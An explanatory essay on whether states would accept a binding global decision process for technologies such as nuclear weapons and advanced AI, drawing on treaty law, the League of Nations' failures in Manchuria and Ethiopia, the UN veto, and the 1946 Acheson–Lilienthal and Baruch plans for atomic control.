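# Would every country accept a global decision process for transformative technology? What wars and treaties show

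## What a global decision process would ask of states

A global decision process is an agreed procedure by which states jointly decide how anyone may develop or use a technology, and its decisions are meant to bind every state. A transformative technology is one that could change the balance of power or the safety of the whole world, and the usual examples are nuclear weapons and advanced artificial intelligence. Governments first tried to build a global decision process for atomic energy in 1946, and in recent years researchers and officials have proposed similar processes for advanced AI.

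A global decision process is meant to address dangers that national rules cannot reach. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) argues that AI products, accidents and misuse all cross borders, so a state that regulates well at home may still fail to protect its own citizens. It adds that governments worried about falling behind their rivals have a motive to regulate too little. A common doubt is that countries that have not managed to stop invading one another would all submit to a joint decision about a technology they badly want. Whether they would depends largely on what they would have to accept, which could range from almost nothing to a great deal.

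### Levels of authority

When states give authority to an international body, lawyers and political scientists call it delegation. Bradley and Kelley (2008), in *The Concept of International Delegation*, sort delegation into eight types. Most of the authority that states might give a body governing a technology falls into five levels: advice, standards, verification, binding decisions and enforcement.

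A state gives up the least when a global body can only advise it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change assesses existing research and sets out options, and no government has to act on them. A state that supports such a panel gives up nothing in law, though it loses some control over which facts its voters treat as settled. Advice can still put pressure on a government. In 2006 the committee that monitors the United Nations treaty against torture called on the United States to close its detention facility at Guantánamo Bay. The committee had no power to compel anyone, but Bradley and Kelley point to the attention its comment received as a sign that non-binding authority can have this effect.

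Standards that look harmless can constrain a state later, because other agreements can give them legal force. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which two United Nations agencies set up in the 1960s, issues international food standards that were originally voluntary. A later World Trade Organization agreement made them the default rules, so a government that wants stricter ones must produce scientific evidence of a risk. The European Union lost a dispute over hormones in beef on this point.

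Verification, or checking that other parties are keeping an agreement, requires states to give up secrecy and some control over who enters the country. It ranges from self-reporting to compulsory on-site inspections. Under the treaty banning landmines, a majority of the parties present and voting can send a fact-finding mission to a member state, which must, within limits, open the areas and installations it controls. A state with a military or commercial lead in a technology has far more to lose from such a visit than a state with no programme in that technology.

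Accepting binding decisions is a bigger step than accepting a standard or an inspection clause, which a state can read before joining. With binding decisions, it agrees in advance to rules that nobody has yet written, including some it will vote against. Some amendments at the International Monetary Fund take effect over a member's objection once 85 percent of the voting power favours them. The fifteen-member United Nations Security Council can bind every UN member after finding a "threat to the peace". Bradley and Kelley observe that this trigger is so vague that it makes the grant of authority very wide. They describe grants of law-making authority as relatively rare.

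Enforcement means that a state cannot ignore a decision and face only disapproval. The Security Council can impose trade sanctions or authorise military force, and the International Criminal Court can imprison people. But much of this power depends on states' cooperation. The Council's military mandates have no effect unless individual states choose to send troops. Judgments of the International Court of Justice bind the states in the case, and the Council may enforce them, but it had never done so when Bradley and Kelley were writing.

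A global decision process by definition makes binding decisions, and anyone worried about cheating will also want verification and enforcement. States seem less willing to accept these stronger commitments. The UN advisory body's report *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) ranks possible functions by institutional "hardness", from scientific consensus-building to compliance and accountability. Feedback collected for the report was that monitoring, verification and enforcement would first need treaty obligations, and that nobody had yet made the case for such obligations on AI. Ho and colleagues list getting states to take part as a key challenge for their proposed standard-setting organisation, while for their proposed expert commission they list politicisation and a limited scientific base.

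### Consent, ratification and withdrawal

Under the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which sets the rules for other treaties, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a state without its consent. A non-party, meaning a state that has not legally bound itself to a treaty, can still take on a duty under it by accepting that duty expressly in writing. Some treaty rules also come to bind non-parties as custom, which is general practice that states accept as law, but custom is little help with a technology too new to have any settled practice. A treaty obtained by a threat or use of force that violates the principles of the United Nations Charter (1945) is void. The Vienna Convention itself has 119 parties, or states legally bound by it, while the United Nations has 193 members.

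A state that has signed a treaty has usually not yet joined it. Where a treaty requires ratification, a signature authenticates the text and expresses willingness to continue the process, but it does not establish consent to be bound, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*. Consent often comes later, in a separate act. For a treaty among many states, that typically means depositing a formal document with a central office such as the United Nations, according to *Treaty Signature* (Bradley, 2011). In the meantime, the signatory must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, unless it makes clear that it will not join. The gap gives a legislature, or the next government, time to refuse, so a count of signatures can overstate how many states will join.

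Most modern treaties also contain a clause that lets states withdraw. Where a treaty has none, the Vienna Convention allows withdrawal only if the parties meant to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and it requires at least twelve months' notice. Easy withdrawal makes joining less risky, but it also makes each state's promise less reassuring to the others, because a state could give notice and, when the period ran out, lawfully do what the treaty forbade.

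Unless a treaty provides otherwise, an amendment binds only the parties that accept it. Rules for a fast-moving technology go out of date, and each revision requires collecting consent again unless the parties have given some body the power to revise the rules over objections. The designers of even a modest technology treaty therefore tend to move towards binding decisions.

### Free-riding and the veto

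A right to refuse lets states free-ride, which means benefiting from others' restraint without accepting any themselves. Suppose ten states are able to build a dangerous system and nine agree to hold back. All ten can see before the talks begin that the tenth would live in a safer world and still be able to build the system.

Even a small gain could tempt people to risk catastrophe. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines an action that saves each person who takes it a fraction of a year's income but devastates civilisation if half of humanity takes it. He thinks a saving of less than 1 percent might be enough to tempt that many people. Governments are not individuals, though, and economists have modelled when states join such agreements despite such temptations.

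A holdout is a state that refuses to join an agreement whose success depends partly on it. A state with a veto can do similar damage from the inside, because it can block a decision that the other members support. Under Chapter V of the United Nations Charter, any Security Council decision beyond procedure needs nine votes, including the concurring votes of the five permanent members: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Any one of the five can therefore block the other fourteen members. But a state with a veto also has less reason to stay outside, because it has little to fear from the body's decisions. Removing the veto later is close to impossible, since an amendment to the Charter needs ratification by all five.

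### Three questions

People who doubt that a global decision process could work often run three questions together.

Low membership in existing AI initiatives is poor evidence that states would refuse to join a global decision process. The United Nations advisory body looked at seven AI initiatives outside the United Nations and found that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, belonged to none of them, but many of those initiatives left out entire parts of the world.

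Whether every state must join depends on the technology. The essential states are those an agreement cannot work without, and they may be few. If only two countries can build a thing, an agreement between them may achieve most of what a universal treaty would. The advisory body took the more demanding view that red lines for AI will be enforceable only with global buy-in. Yet its report also notes that the cost of any given AI system falls over time while the cost of the most advanced systems rises. That suggests that few states are essential to an agreement on frontier systems, and many more are essential to one on older systems that have become cheap.

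A treaty cannot bind a state that stays out, but its parties can agree to offer that state access, restrict trade with it or, at the extreme, use force against it. Some measures don't need the target's consent. By 2023, for example, the United States, Japan and the Netherlands had restricted sales of certain AI chips and chip-making equipment to China.

Even if some states would almost certainly refuse to consent, a global decision process would fail only if every state were essential to it and nothing could be done about the ones that refused.

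### The argument from war

The doubt about invasions is worth setting out in steps, because it is more than a debating point.

1. The rule against invading another state is among the most widely accepted rules in the world. Every member of the United Nations has taken it on by joining.
2. States break it all the same.
3. A rule over a transformative technology would ask states to give up something they prize, with no broader acceptance and no stronger enforcement behind it.
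4. States that break the rule against invasion would treat the technology rule no better.
5. Some states would therefore refuse the technology rule or break it.
6. One refusal or breach is enough to defeat its purpose.
7. A global decision process that rests on voluntary cooperation would therefore fail.

Bostrom makes a shorter version of this argument. He considers a technology that gives an advantage to whichever state strikes first. He expects that states would fail to restrain themselves without effective global governance, since they have often failed at easier problems: "Human history is covered head to foot with the pockmarks of war."

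Almost every step of this argument can be disputed. States may have widely accepted the rule against invasion only because it restricts them little, since the Charter permits self-defence and governments can disagree about what qualifies. The second premise depends on how often states invade weaker neighbours, which is hard to judge from the news because it covers invasions but not the years in which a state leaves a weaker neighbour alone.

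The comparison in the third and fourth premises could make the technology rule look either harder or easier to keep. A laboratory may be easier to hide than an army crossing a border, which makes the rule look harder to keep. But a state that cheats on a sufficiently dangerous technology endangers itself, while one that invades a weak neighbour often does not. Scholars of war also have specific explanations for why states fight when a deal would do them less harm, and these may or may not apply to negotiations over technology.

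The fifth premise combines refusing a rule with breaking one, which are different failures. Invaders had very often accepted the rule they broke. War is therefore direct evidence about whether states follow the rules they have accepted, but much weaker evidence about whether they will accept a rule in the first place.

### Whether one exception is enough

The argument depends heavily on the sixth premise, and Bostrom's paper contains the strongest case for it. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear explosion with a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Out of millions of people, a few would want to destroy a city, and a treaty would stop them only if every government could stop its own citizens. He hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless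 the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably prevent small groups from acting illegally, no reliable mechanism solves coordination problems between states, and people and governments have widely varying motives, a few of them destructive. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade.

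The case most relevant to the argument from war is a biological discovery so potent that one malicious use could kill billions. Bostrom writes that it would then be "unacceptable if even a single state fails" to put the necessary controls in place. This includes a well-governed state that refuses out of respect for its citizens' privacy, which would be as dangerous as a lawless one.

His other scenarios are less demanding. The relevant actors might be two superpowers or a handful of states if the danger is a first strike between great powers. If the danger is more like a much worse version of global warming, damage builds up slowly from many sources, and he accepts that a few polluters could slip through. The sixth premise is true of only some technologies, so anyone who relies on it has to show that it holds for the one they are discussing.

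Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson, replying in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, doubted the related claim that small groups are becoming able to do ever more damage, and had seen no data series showing such a trend. He also worried that reasoning from very unlikely extremes leads to bad policy, much as lawyers warn that extreme cases make bad law. That is a serious objection to building a world authority now on the basis of a thought experiment. Bostrom would reply that agreement takes time, because holdouts and domestic opposition can delay it for decades, and by the time one reluctant country agrees, another may have changed its mind.

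If the hypothesis is true, controls must reach everywhere, but not every state strictly has to agree to them. Bostrom acknowledges that a single superpower would in theory be sufficient if it were dominant enough to impose a scheme on everyone else in an emergency. He also acknowledges the risk of such a strong authority. If a harmful ideology captured a world government, there might be no alternative still being tried anywhere to show people that a better way existed.

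## The League of Nations and the invasions of the 1930s

The League of Nations began work in January 1920 as the first worldwide organisation whose main purpose was to keep the peace. Its founding treaty, the Covenant, contained a rule against invasion and a procedure for punishing states that broke it. In the 1930s the League failed to protect two of its members. Japan took Manchuria from China between 1931 and 1933, and Italy conquered Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936. Both Japan and Italy had accepted the rule against invasion when they joined the League in 1920.

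### How the League's rules worked

In Article 10 of the Covenant, members promised to "respect and preserve as against external aggression" one another's territory and independence. The promise to preserve required members to help victims of aggression as well as refrain from it themselves. But Article 10 did not specify what help a member owed. It left the League's Council, a small body of great powers and elected members, to advise on that in each case.

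The Covenant did not ban war outright. Members had to take any serious dispute to arbitration, a court or the Council, and they could not go to war until three months after the ruling. Under Article 16, a member that went to war in disregard of this procedure had automatically committed an act of war against all the others, and they had to cut off trade and financial relations with it immediately. The Council could only recommend what military forces each government should contribute.

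Governments soon began to reconsider automatic sanctions. In 1921 the Assembly, where every member had one vote, adopted amendments that would have let the Council give an opinion on whether a member had breached the Covenant, recommend a date for sanctions to start and postpone them for particular members. The amendments never came into force, but they suggest that many governments already wanted a way to avoid the full burden of Article 16.

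Article 5 required every member represented at a meeting of the Council or the Assembly to agree to most decisions, which gave each of them a veto. But the votes of the parties to a dispute did not count when either body reported on it under Article 15, so an invader could not block a report on its own invasion.

### Who belonged and who left

*The Covenant of the League of Nations*, from the US State Department's Office of the Historian, lists 63 states that belonged to the League at one time or another. Membership peaked at 60 in late September 1934, counting Japan and Germany, which had given notice of withdrawal but were still members. Without them the peak was 58, the figure in E-International Relations' *The League of Nations* (2021).

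The United States was the most important country that never joined the League. President Woodrow Wilson had called for an association of nations in 1918, but the United States never ratified the Covenant, and when it made its own peace with Germany in 1921, it stipulated that the Covenant did not bind it. It still often cooperated with the League. It joined the International Labour Organisation in 1934, and a brochure by the League's secretariat described the League's relations with the United States as closer than those with any other non-member (League of Nations, 1936).

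Any member could leave after two years' notice, and Japan, Germany and Italy all did. Japan gave notice on 27 March 1933, a month after the Assembly condemned its conduct in Manchuria. Germany gave notice in October 1933, complaining that the heavily armed states had refused to disarm and had denied it equal rights. Italy gave notice on 11 December 1937, after conquering Ethiopia. The League expelled only the Soviet Union, which had joined in 1934, after it attacked Finland in 1939.

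### The Kellogg–Briand Pact

The Covenant still allowed some wars, and a separate treaty, the Kellogg–Briand Pact, was meant to close that gap. Its parties renounced war "as an instrument of national policy" in their relations with one another and agreed to settle all their disputes by peaceful means. Fifteen states signed it in Paris on 27 August 1928, and IILJ's *General Treaty for the Renunciation of War* (1928) lists Germany, Italy and Japan among them. About sixty states eventually joined, including the United States and the Soviet Union, which were both outside the League at the time.

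The Pact had no enforcement clause and provided no council to judge breaches, no inquiry to establish facts, and no penalties. World History Commons notes that many people see it as largely ineffective for this reason, although it later gave prosecutors at Nuremberg and Tokyo a legal basis for charging leaders with crimes against peace. Scholars still dispute whether it reduced conquest in the long run.

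The Kellogg-Briand Pact did not restrain its early members for long. Japan was the last of the fifteen original signatories to deposit its ratification, on 24 July 1929, according to the University of Marburg's *Kellogg-Briand Pact 1928* (1928). Its troops began seizing Manchuria a little over two years later. Governments could join the Pact without accepting inspectors, paying for sanctions or obeying anyone's future decisions, so its wide membership is weak evidence that states would consent to a body with real authority.

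### Manchuria, 1931–1933

In 1931 Japan held leased territory in Manchuria, in north-east China, controlled the South Manchuria Railway and kept troops along the line. On the night of 18 September, Japanese troops attacked the city of Mukden and several other places. Japan maintained that they were acting in self-defence.

The Council took up the dispute under Article 11, which covered any war or threat of war. Action under that article seems to have required a unanimous vote, including Japan's. On 30 September Japan accepted a resolution that noted its promise to withdraw its troops into the railway zone, but on 8 October its army bombed the town of Chinchow. On 24 October Japan alone voted against a draft Council resolution calling for withdrawal. The Council's president declared the resolution "adopted unanimously except for one vote". *The Report of the Assembly of the League of Nations*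 (1933), a commentary in an American law journal, notes that the Assembly later made clear the resolution had failed.

In December the Council, this time with Japan's consent, appointed a commission of inquiry under a British peer, the Earl of Lytton. *The League of Nations Starts Its Conciliation Machinery* explains that the commission's task was to supply the League with information, not to work out a final settlement. By the time the commission set off in February 1932, Japanese troops had taken Chinchow and were taking Harbin, in the north. The commissioners signed their report on 4 September 1932. Eleven days later Japan formally recognised Manchukuo, the state that Japanese officials had organised in the occupied territory.

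The Lytton Report found that China and Japan both had legitimate grievances but had not exhausted peaceful ways of settling them. It also found that the Manchurian independence movement could not have succeeded without Japanese troops, and that Japanese officials held the real power in Manchukuo. It proposed a self-governing Manchuria under Chinese sovereignty, with protection for Japan's economic interests, rather than a simple return to the old arrangements.

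On 24 February 1933 the Assembly adopted its own report, which drew heavily on Lytton's, by 42 votes to 1, with Siam abstaining. Japan cast the only vote against, which did not count because China had by then brought the dispute under Article 15. The Assembly rejected Japan's claim of self-defence, recommended that Japan withdraw its troops into the railway zone and opposed any recognition of Manchukuo. The Japanese delegation walked out. In little more than a week Japan's army had occupied another Chinese province, Jehol.

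The Assembly had no plan for making Japan comply. *Resolution Adopted by the Assembly of the League of Nations* (1933), passed the same day and reprinted by the Office of the Historian, only set up an advisory committee "to follow the situation" and help governments coordinate. The United States agreed to take part without voting rights, and the Soviet Union declined.

The wording of Article 16 let members avoid imposing sanctions. The article applied only when a member had resorted to war, and Japan had never declared war. The Assembly's report accepted that Japanese troops had seized a large part of China by force, but it also described many features of the case as having no exact parallel elsewhere.

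The decision rule did damage in the autumn of 1931, when it let Japan block a demand for its own withdrawal before the occupation was complete. It does not explain the League's limited response in 1933, when members used a procedure that Japan could not block but did little more than deliver a verdict. Incomplete membership explains more, since sanctions on Japan would have been much weaker without the United States and the Soviet Union. But the League's leading members had shown little interest in sanctions anyway. *After the Enquiry the Lytton Report* describes a group of smaller states, including Sweden, Ireland and Czechoslovakia, that hoped for a swift decision against Japan, while Britain and France tried to persuade Japan to make concessions.

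### Abyssinia, 1935–1936

Italy prepared openly to invade Ethiopia. Bunk's *Beyond / Comparison* puts the force gathered in Italy's East African colonies at nearly 390,000 troops and 100,000 support staff. Italian ships supplied it through the Suez Canal, which Britain could have closed.

Italy invaded Ethiopia on 3 October 1935, and the League moved much faster than it had over Manchuria. On 7 October the Council found that Italy had broken Article 12, the promise to try peaceful settlement first. The unanimity rule did not delay sanctions, because each government judged for itself whether it had to act. A committee of all the members except Italy and Ethiopia coordinated the measures. In a later protest, included in a chronology on ibiblio, Italy objected on legal grounds, arguing that the League itself had never decided on sanctions and that each government had acted on its own.

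Most League members took part in the 1935 sanctions against Italy. By early November, 47 governments had agreed to cut off loans and credits and 46 had agreed to stop importing Italian goods, according to the Ashburton Guardian's *Nations and Sanctions* (1935). Economic historian Ristuccia's *1935 Sanctions Against Italy* names eight members that opposed sanctions: Albania, Austria, Chile, Hungary, Paraguay, El Salvador, Switzerland and Venezuela.

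The sanctions came into force on 18 November. Besides the bans on loans and imports, they stopped arms sales to Italy and the export of certain war materials that came mainly from League members. They did not cover oil, coal, pig iron or steel, and the Suez Canal stayed open to Italian ships.

Even these limited measures might have worked with more time. Strang (2024), in *Collective failure*, estimates that the boycott of Italian goods would have taken roughly a year to exhaust Italy's foreign currency reserves. Governments expected the war to last longer and thought they could add pressure in stages. Instead, Italian troops entered Addis Ababa, the Ethiopian capital, on 5 May 1936, less than six months after sanctions began. British officials later said Italy had escaped financial disaster because it had kept its access to key commodities and had won before its reserves ran out, according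 to the historian Nicholas Mulder, whose work Providence discusses in *Relearning the Economic Lessons of Great Power Conflict* (2023).

The Assembly recommended an end to sanctions on 4 July, and members lifted them on 15 July. Britain recognised Italy's annexation of Ethiopia in April 1938.

### The missing oil embargo

Oil is the best test of how much America's absence from the League mattered. In February 1936 a committee of League experts concluded that a universal oil embargo on Italy would become fully effective after about three to three and a half months. It said an embargo by League members alone would also work if the United States limited its oil exports to Italy to their normal pre-1935 level. Otherwise, the embargo would only make oil more expensive and harder for Italy to buy.

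The United States was unlikely to restrict its oil sales to Italy. Strang points out that it produced two-thirds of the world's oil and that its neutrality legislation did not allow President Franklin Roosevelt to impose an oil embargo. The Nation's *Do Sanctions Work?* adds that the Senate refused to give him that power. American oil shipments to Italy rose fivefold. This was almost pure free-riding, since American companies profited from a market that others were considering giving up.

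Historians still disagree about whether an oil embargo against Italy could have succeeded. In an early version of his study, Ristuccia concluded that an embargo on crude oil would have failed unless the United States actively joined in. He later changed his mind, finding in *The 1935 Sanctions against Italy* (2000) that Italy was vulnerable to an embargo that also covered fuel oil and the residues its refineries used. He argued that such an embargo could have worked if the United States had merely kept its exports at peacetime levels.

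An oil embargo probably would not have stopped the Italian army directly, though. The League's experts estimated that Italy had at least 700,000 tonnes of oil in stock in December 1935 and that the campaign used at most 30,000 tonnes a month. The army could have kept fighting for nearly two years if the government had given it priority over all other users. To work, an embargo would have had to cause fuel shortages in industry and transport at home until Mussolini gave up. He reportedly told Hitler in 1938 that mineral sanctions would have forced him to retreat "within a week", but that is hard to reconcile with the size of Italy's stocks.

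### Lack of power or lack of will

Strang's account gives considerable support to the view that the League failed because it lacked the power to stop a determined invader. The League could not count on the United States, Germany or Japan to respect its sanctions, and harsher measures might have provoked Italy into attacking League members. No government was willing to risk a war with Italy for Ethiopia's sake.

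The rival view is that the leading members declined to use the power they had. Ristuccia blames the failure largely on the ambiguous policy of Britain and France, which wanted both to uphold the League and to keep Italy as a partner against Nazi Germany. The British government had reason to support sanctions because voters strongly favoured the League and a general election was due in the autumn of 1935, but above all it wanted to avoid fighting Italy. While sanctions were in force, British and French politicians privately considered letting Mussolini have part of Ethiopia in return for peace. When the British foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, proposed an oil embargo in March 1936, opponents in both cabinets blocked it.

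The option of closing the Suez Canal suggests that the League was not powerless. Ristuccia quotes another historian's finding that the British Admiralty thought a naval blockade and the closure of the canal would force Italy to give in. Neither measure needed American oil companies to cooperate. British and French leaders ruled both out because the risk of war was too great.

That risk was real, and Germany was rearming at the time. But Britain and France had the means to act and chose not to take the risk. American absence made their choice harder because it made an oil embargo, which was much less dangerous than a blockade, less likely to work. They had to weigh an embargo that might fail against a blockade that would be effective but might start a war.

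The sanctions on Italy suggest that a country's absence from a global decision process matters mainly when its cooperation is essential to a particular decision. Most of the countries outside the League made little difference to the sanctions. The United States mattered because it controlled a commodity that an effective embargo had to cover. But US consent would not have guaranteed an effective embargo, because League members had promised to cut off all trade with an aggressor and then left out the goods that mattered most.

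After Italy invaded Ethiopia, some members openly acknowledged that the League's promise of collective action no longer held. UN Geneva's *Chronology* (2022) records that in May 1938 the Council took note that Switzerland would no longer take part in sanctions and declared that it would not ask Switzerland to do so. Switzerland remained a member of the League.

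## The veto, the plan to control atomic energy, and the Korean War, 1945–1950

According to James (2024), in *The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes*, the governments that planned the United Nations thought the League of Nations had failed because too many members held a veto, it could not command a military response, and the United States was absent. These problems were hard to solve together because giving a council the power to order military action would also give the countries with the largest armies more reason to stay out of it.

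### Why five states received a veto

President Roosevelt wanted the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China to act as "Four Policemen" after the war. The leaders of all four countries favoured a great-power veto on most questions, but they disagreed about whether a great power should vote on a dispute in which it was involved. The American, British and Chinese governments at first wanted such a state to abstain. Stalin refused, and the Soviet Union had good reason to fear a council on which it would have few friends. But letting a great power vote on its own disputes also began to appeal to Roosevelt, who worried in January 1945 that a quarrel with Mexico might come before the Council while the United States had no vote.

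The Yalta conference settled the matter in February 1945, and the compromise became Article 27 of the Charter. A party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on settling it peacefully, but a permanent member can veto sanctions or military action, even against itself. The veto does not apply to procedural questions, but the great powers added that they could veto a decision on whether a question was procedural. In 1946, Time reported, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko vetoed a resolution on Spain. When the Council voted 8 to 2 that he had no right to do so, he vetoed that decision as well.

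Supporters of the veto argued that a Council without one would either lose its most important members or end up fighting them. The risk of losing them was real. President Truman later wrote that without the veto "no arrangement would have passed the Senate". Wu (1972) adds in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress, that the administration itself would not let the Council order American troops into an unknown future action. On the risk of war, the American senator Tom Connally said that any Council decision against the determined opposition of permanent members "would mean war, not peace", according to the National Library of New Zealand's record of a later debate.

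Many smaller states objected to the veto when the founding conference met in San Francisco in April 1945. Herbert Evatt of Australia accepted a veto over the use of force, because the great powers would do most of the fighting, but not "a veto on a talking match". On 1 June the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, announced that the veto would cover even the discussion of a dispute. Stalin gave up that demand a few days later, but the great powers conceded little else. Connally tore up a copy of the draft Charter in front of the delegates to show them that defeating the veto would mean losing the Charter. The committee then approved the veto by 30 votes to 2, with 15 abstentions.

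France shows how much a veto could change a government's attitude. Before the conference, it had signalled that it would not take a permanent seat and had spoken for the less powerful countries. It changed its mind once it realised that others would have a veto anyway. James quotes a French diplomat who saw the veto as a means of "preventing the Council from meddling unduly in affairs which are our own".

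James argues that the number of vetoes, the states that held them and the decisions they covered could all have been different. In his view, only the vetoes of the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were indispensable, because the organisation could not have existed without those three states. They could therefore set conditions for joining. Even so, dozens of other states gave up the veto they would have had under the League's Covenant and agreed to obey Council decisions they could not block. The US Senate, which had rejected the Covenant, approved the Charter by 89 votes to 2. In return for this wide membership, the founders accepted a Council that could not act against any of its five permanent members. This limit mattered greatly when permanent members later vetoed resolutions on their own invasions.

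### The Acheson–Lilienthal report

Delegates signed the United Nations Charter on 26 June 1945, about three weeks before the first test of an atomic bomb. The Charter contained no system for controlling the new weapon. In December the American, British and Soviet foreign ministers proposed a UN Atomic Energy Commission to design one, and the General Assembly created it the following month. The American government asked a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, to prepare its position. David Lilienthal, the head of a public power authority, led the committee's five consultants, who included J. Robert Oppenheimer, the leading physicist of the wartime bomb project. The consultants wrote *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), better known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

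The simplest scheme would have let countries run their own atomic industries, made them promise not to build bombs and sent inspectors to check. The consultants thought this would fail. Their first reason, Wu explains, was that peaceful and military atomic programmes share many of the same materials and processes. Inspectors would therefore have to follow uranium all the way from the mine, and at many points they would have to judge what a government intended to do with a plant that looked lawful.

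The consultants also doubted that anyone could staff such an inspectorate well. Inspectors would need to keep up with a fast-moving science, but good scientists would not want to spend their careers as police. Large numbers of foreign inspectors would cause friction everywhere, and the consultants expected Americans to dislike them as much as anyone else would. Above all, countries running dangerous plants would suspect one another of cheating, which would give each a reason to start a secret programme.

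The Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own and run the dangerous stages of atomic energy production itself: uranium and thorium mines, refineries, and the reactors and plants that could produce material for bombs. The advantage was that nobody would need to judge a country's intentions, because a country operating its own uranium mine would be breaking the rules whatever it planned to do with the uranium. Countries could still run less dangerous facilities under licence, such as research reactors and power stations that used "denatured" fuel, which was treated so that it could not easily be used in a bomb.

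The consultants also planned for the possibility that the plan would collapse. The Authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that no state could gain a decisive lead by seizing the ones on its territory. The consultants estimated that a state that seized them would need about a year to build enough weapons to pose a serious threat. Other countries could use that year to respond, probably by going to war. Acheson saw the plan mainly as a warning device. It contained no punishments, because the consultants regarded those as a political question outside their competence.

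Some of the technical assumptions behind the plan were wrong. Denaturing does not work as the consultants believed, as Zaidi and Dafoe note in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021). Prospectors later found uranium where nobody had expected it in 1946, which would have made it harder for one authority to control every source. But the consultants' main worry about inspection was sound, because a country can learn a great deal about making bombs from a peaceful programme. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 nevertheless relied on inspecting national facilities instead of owning them.

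### The Baruch Plan

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. Baruch revised the consultants' plan and presented it to the Commission on 14 June 1946 in a speech published as *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946). He kept the proposed international authority, which would own or manage all potentially dangerous activities and inspect or license the rest. But he left more room for private mining, after mining companies objected to international ownership.

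His proposals would have taken effect in roughly this order:

1. States would agree on a charter for the authority and ratify it.
2. The authority would survey the world's uranium and thorium and bring them under its control.
3. It would take over dangerous activities in stages, and the United States would hand over control and information as each stage required.
4. Once the whole system was working, including its punishments, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of its existing ones and ensure that the authority had full knowledge of how to make them.

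Baruch did not say how long any of this would take. Wu finds that the United States never promised anything more precise than to give up its bombs once effective safeguards were in place.

His most important addition was a set of penalties for possessing a bomb or the material for one, for seizing or obstructing the authority's plants, and for running dangerous projects without a licence. He also insisted that "there must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". He thought the Council would have no time for a long argument, because a country that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

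Only a year earlier, the American government had insisted on a veto for itself. Its negotiators replied that states would be giving up the veto voluntarily, and only on atomic energy. Wu suggests that the change came from terror of the bomb and growing distrust of the Soviet Union, which had already used its veto often.

Several prominent Americans thought that abolishing the veto, as Baruch demanded, would achieve nothing. Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, pointed out that if a country broke the treaty, the others would be free to respond as they saw fit, even by declaring war, and no veto in the Council could stop them. His objection is hard to answer, because the veto existed on account of the danger of punishing a great power, and abolishing it would not have reduced that danger. It would have allowed a majority made up largely of America's friends to lawfully order the punishment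 of the Soviet Union, so Soviet leaders had good reason to refuse.

### The Soviet counter-proposal

On 19 June 1946, Gromyko presented the Soviet plan, a treaty that would ban the production and use of atomic weapons and require states to destroy all existing ones within three months after it took effect. Breaking the treaty would be a crime against humanity, but each country would set the penalties in its own laws. Two committees under the Security Council would handle scientific exchange and compliance, and the veto would stay.

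By then the Soviet Union was already in a small minority. In *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State*, Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, relayed a Soviet press report that Australia, Canada, Britain, China, Brazil and Mexico had all endorsed Baruch's proposals at the same meeting.

Under Gromyko's plan, states would accept a strict rule with little verification and almost no international enforcement. The plan resembled the Kellogg–Briand Pact in this respect, and Baruch had already warned in his speech that governments had tried renunciation alone before, without success. The Soviet position shifted a little over time. Soviet negotiators accepted periodic inspections of declared facilities but offered almost nothing on the search for hidden ones. In 1947 they proposed that the control body could decide by majority vote "in appropriate cases".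 Wu thinks the Americans may have missed a chance to bargain by not exploring what this meant.

### Who would move first

Both plans were meant to end with no country owning atomic weapons. They differed over what had to happen before the United States gave up its bombs, and each government could see serious dangers in the sequence the other proposed.

If the United States had destroyed its weapons first, no inspectors would yet have been at work. It had sent most of its troops home after the war, while the Soviet Union had kept large armies, and American officials relied on the bomb to make up the difference. The Soviet side itself acknowledged that there was no guarantee a second agreement, on inspection, would follow. Information released during the talks might also have helped Soviet scientists. Truman told Baruch that the country should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that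 others could not arm against it.

If the Soviet Union had moved first, it would have let foreigners survey its uranium and find its atomic facilities while the Americans went on making bombs. The United States could then have left the agreement and kept the information, or used it to choose targets. Wallace compared this to a card game in which the Soviet Union had only two cards, the secrecy of its scientific progress and of its uranium supplies. Baruch was asking to see both before the United States decided whether to keep playing. Inspectors might also have revealed how badly the war had weakened the Soviet Union.

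Splitting the process into smaller stages could not remove the problem. The United States had the bomb and the Soviet Union did not, so every stage would still have given one of them an advantage. Zaidi and Dafoe add that the two governments needed opposite things from an inspection system. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would probably have looked to Soviet leaders like a threat to their country's survival.

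The negotiators could not agree on what destroying a bomb meant. Soviet delegates wanted a commitment to destroy the weapons but agreed that the nuclear fuel inside them should be kept for peaceful use. The Americans objected that the fuel was the real danger, since anyone who had it could build another bomb. Soviet delegates replied that they would not discuss controlling the fuel separately from destroying the weapons.

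### The vote of December 1946

At the end of December 1946 the Commission approved a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. According to OSTI, the science information office of the US energy department, the Soviet Union said it abstained because the plan did not prohibit the bomb.

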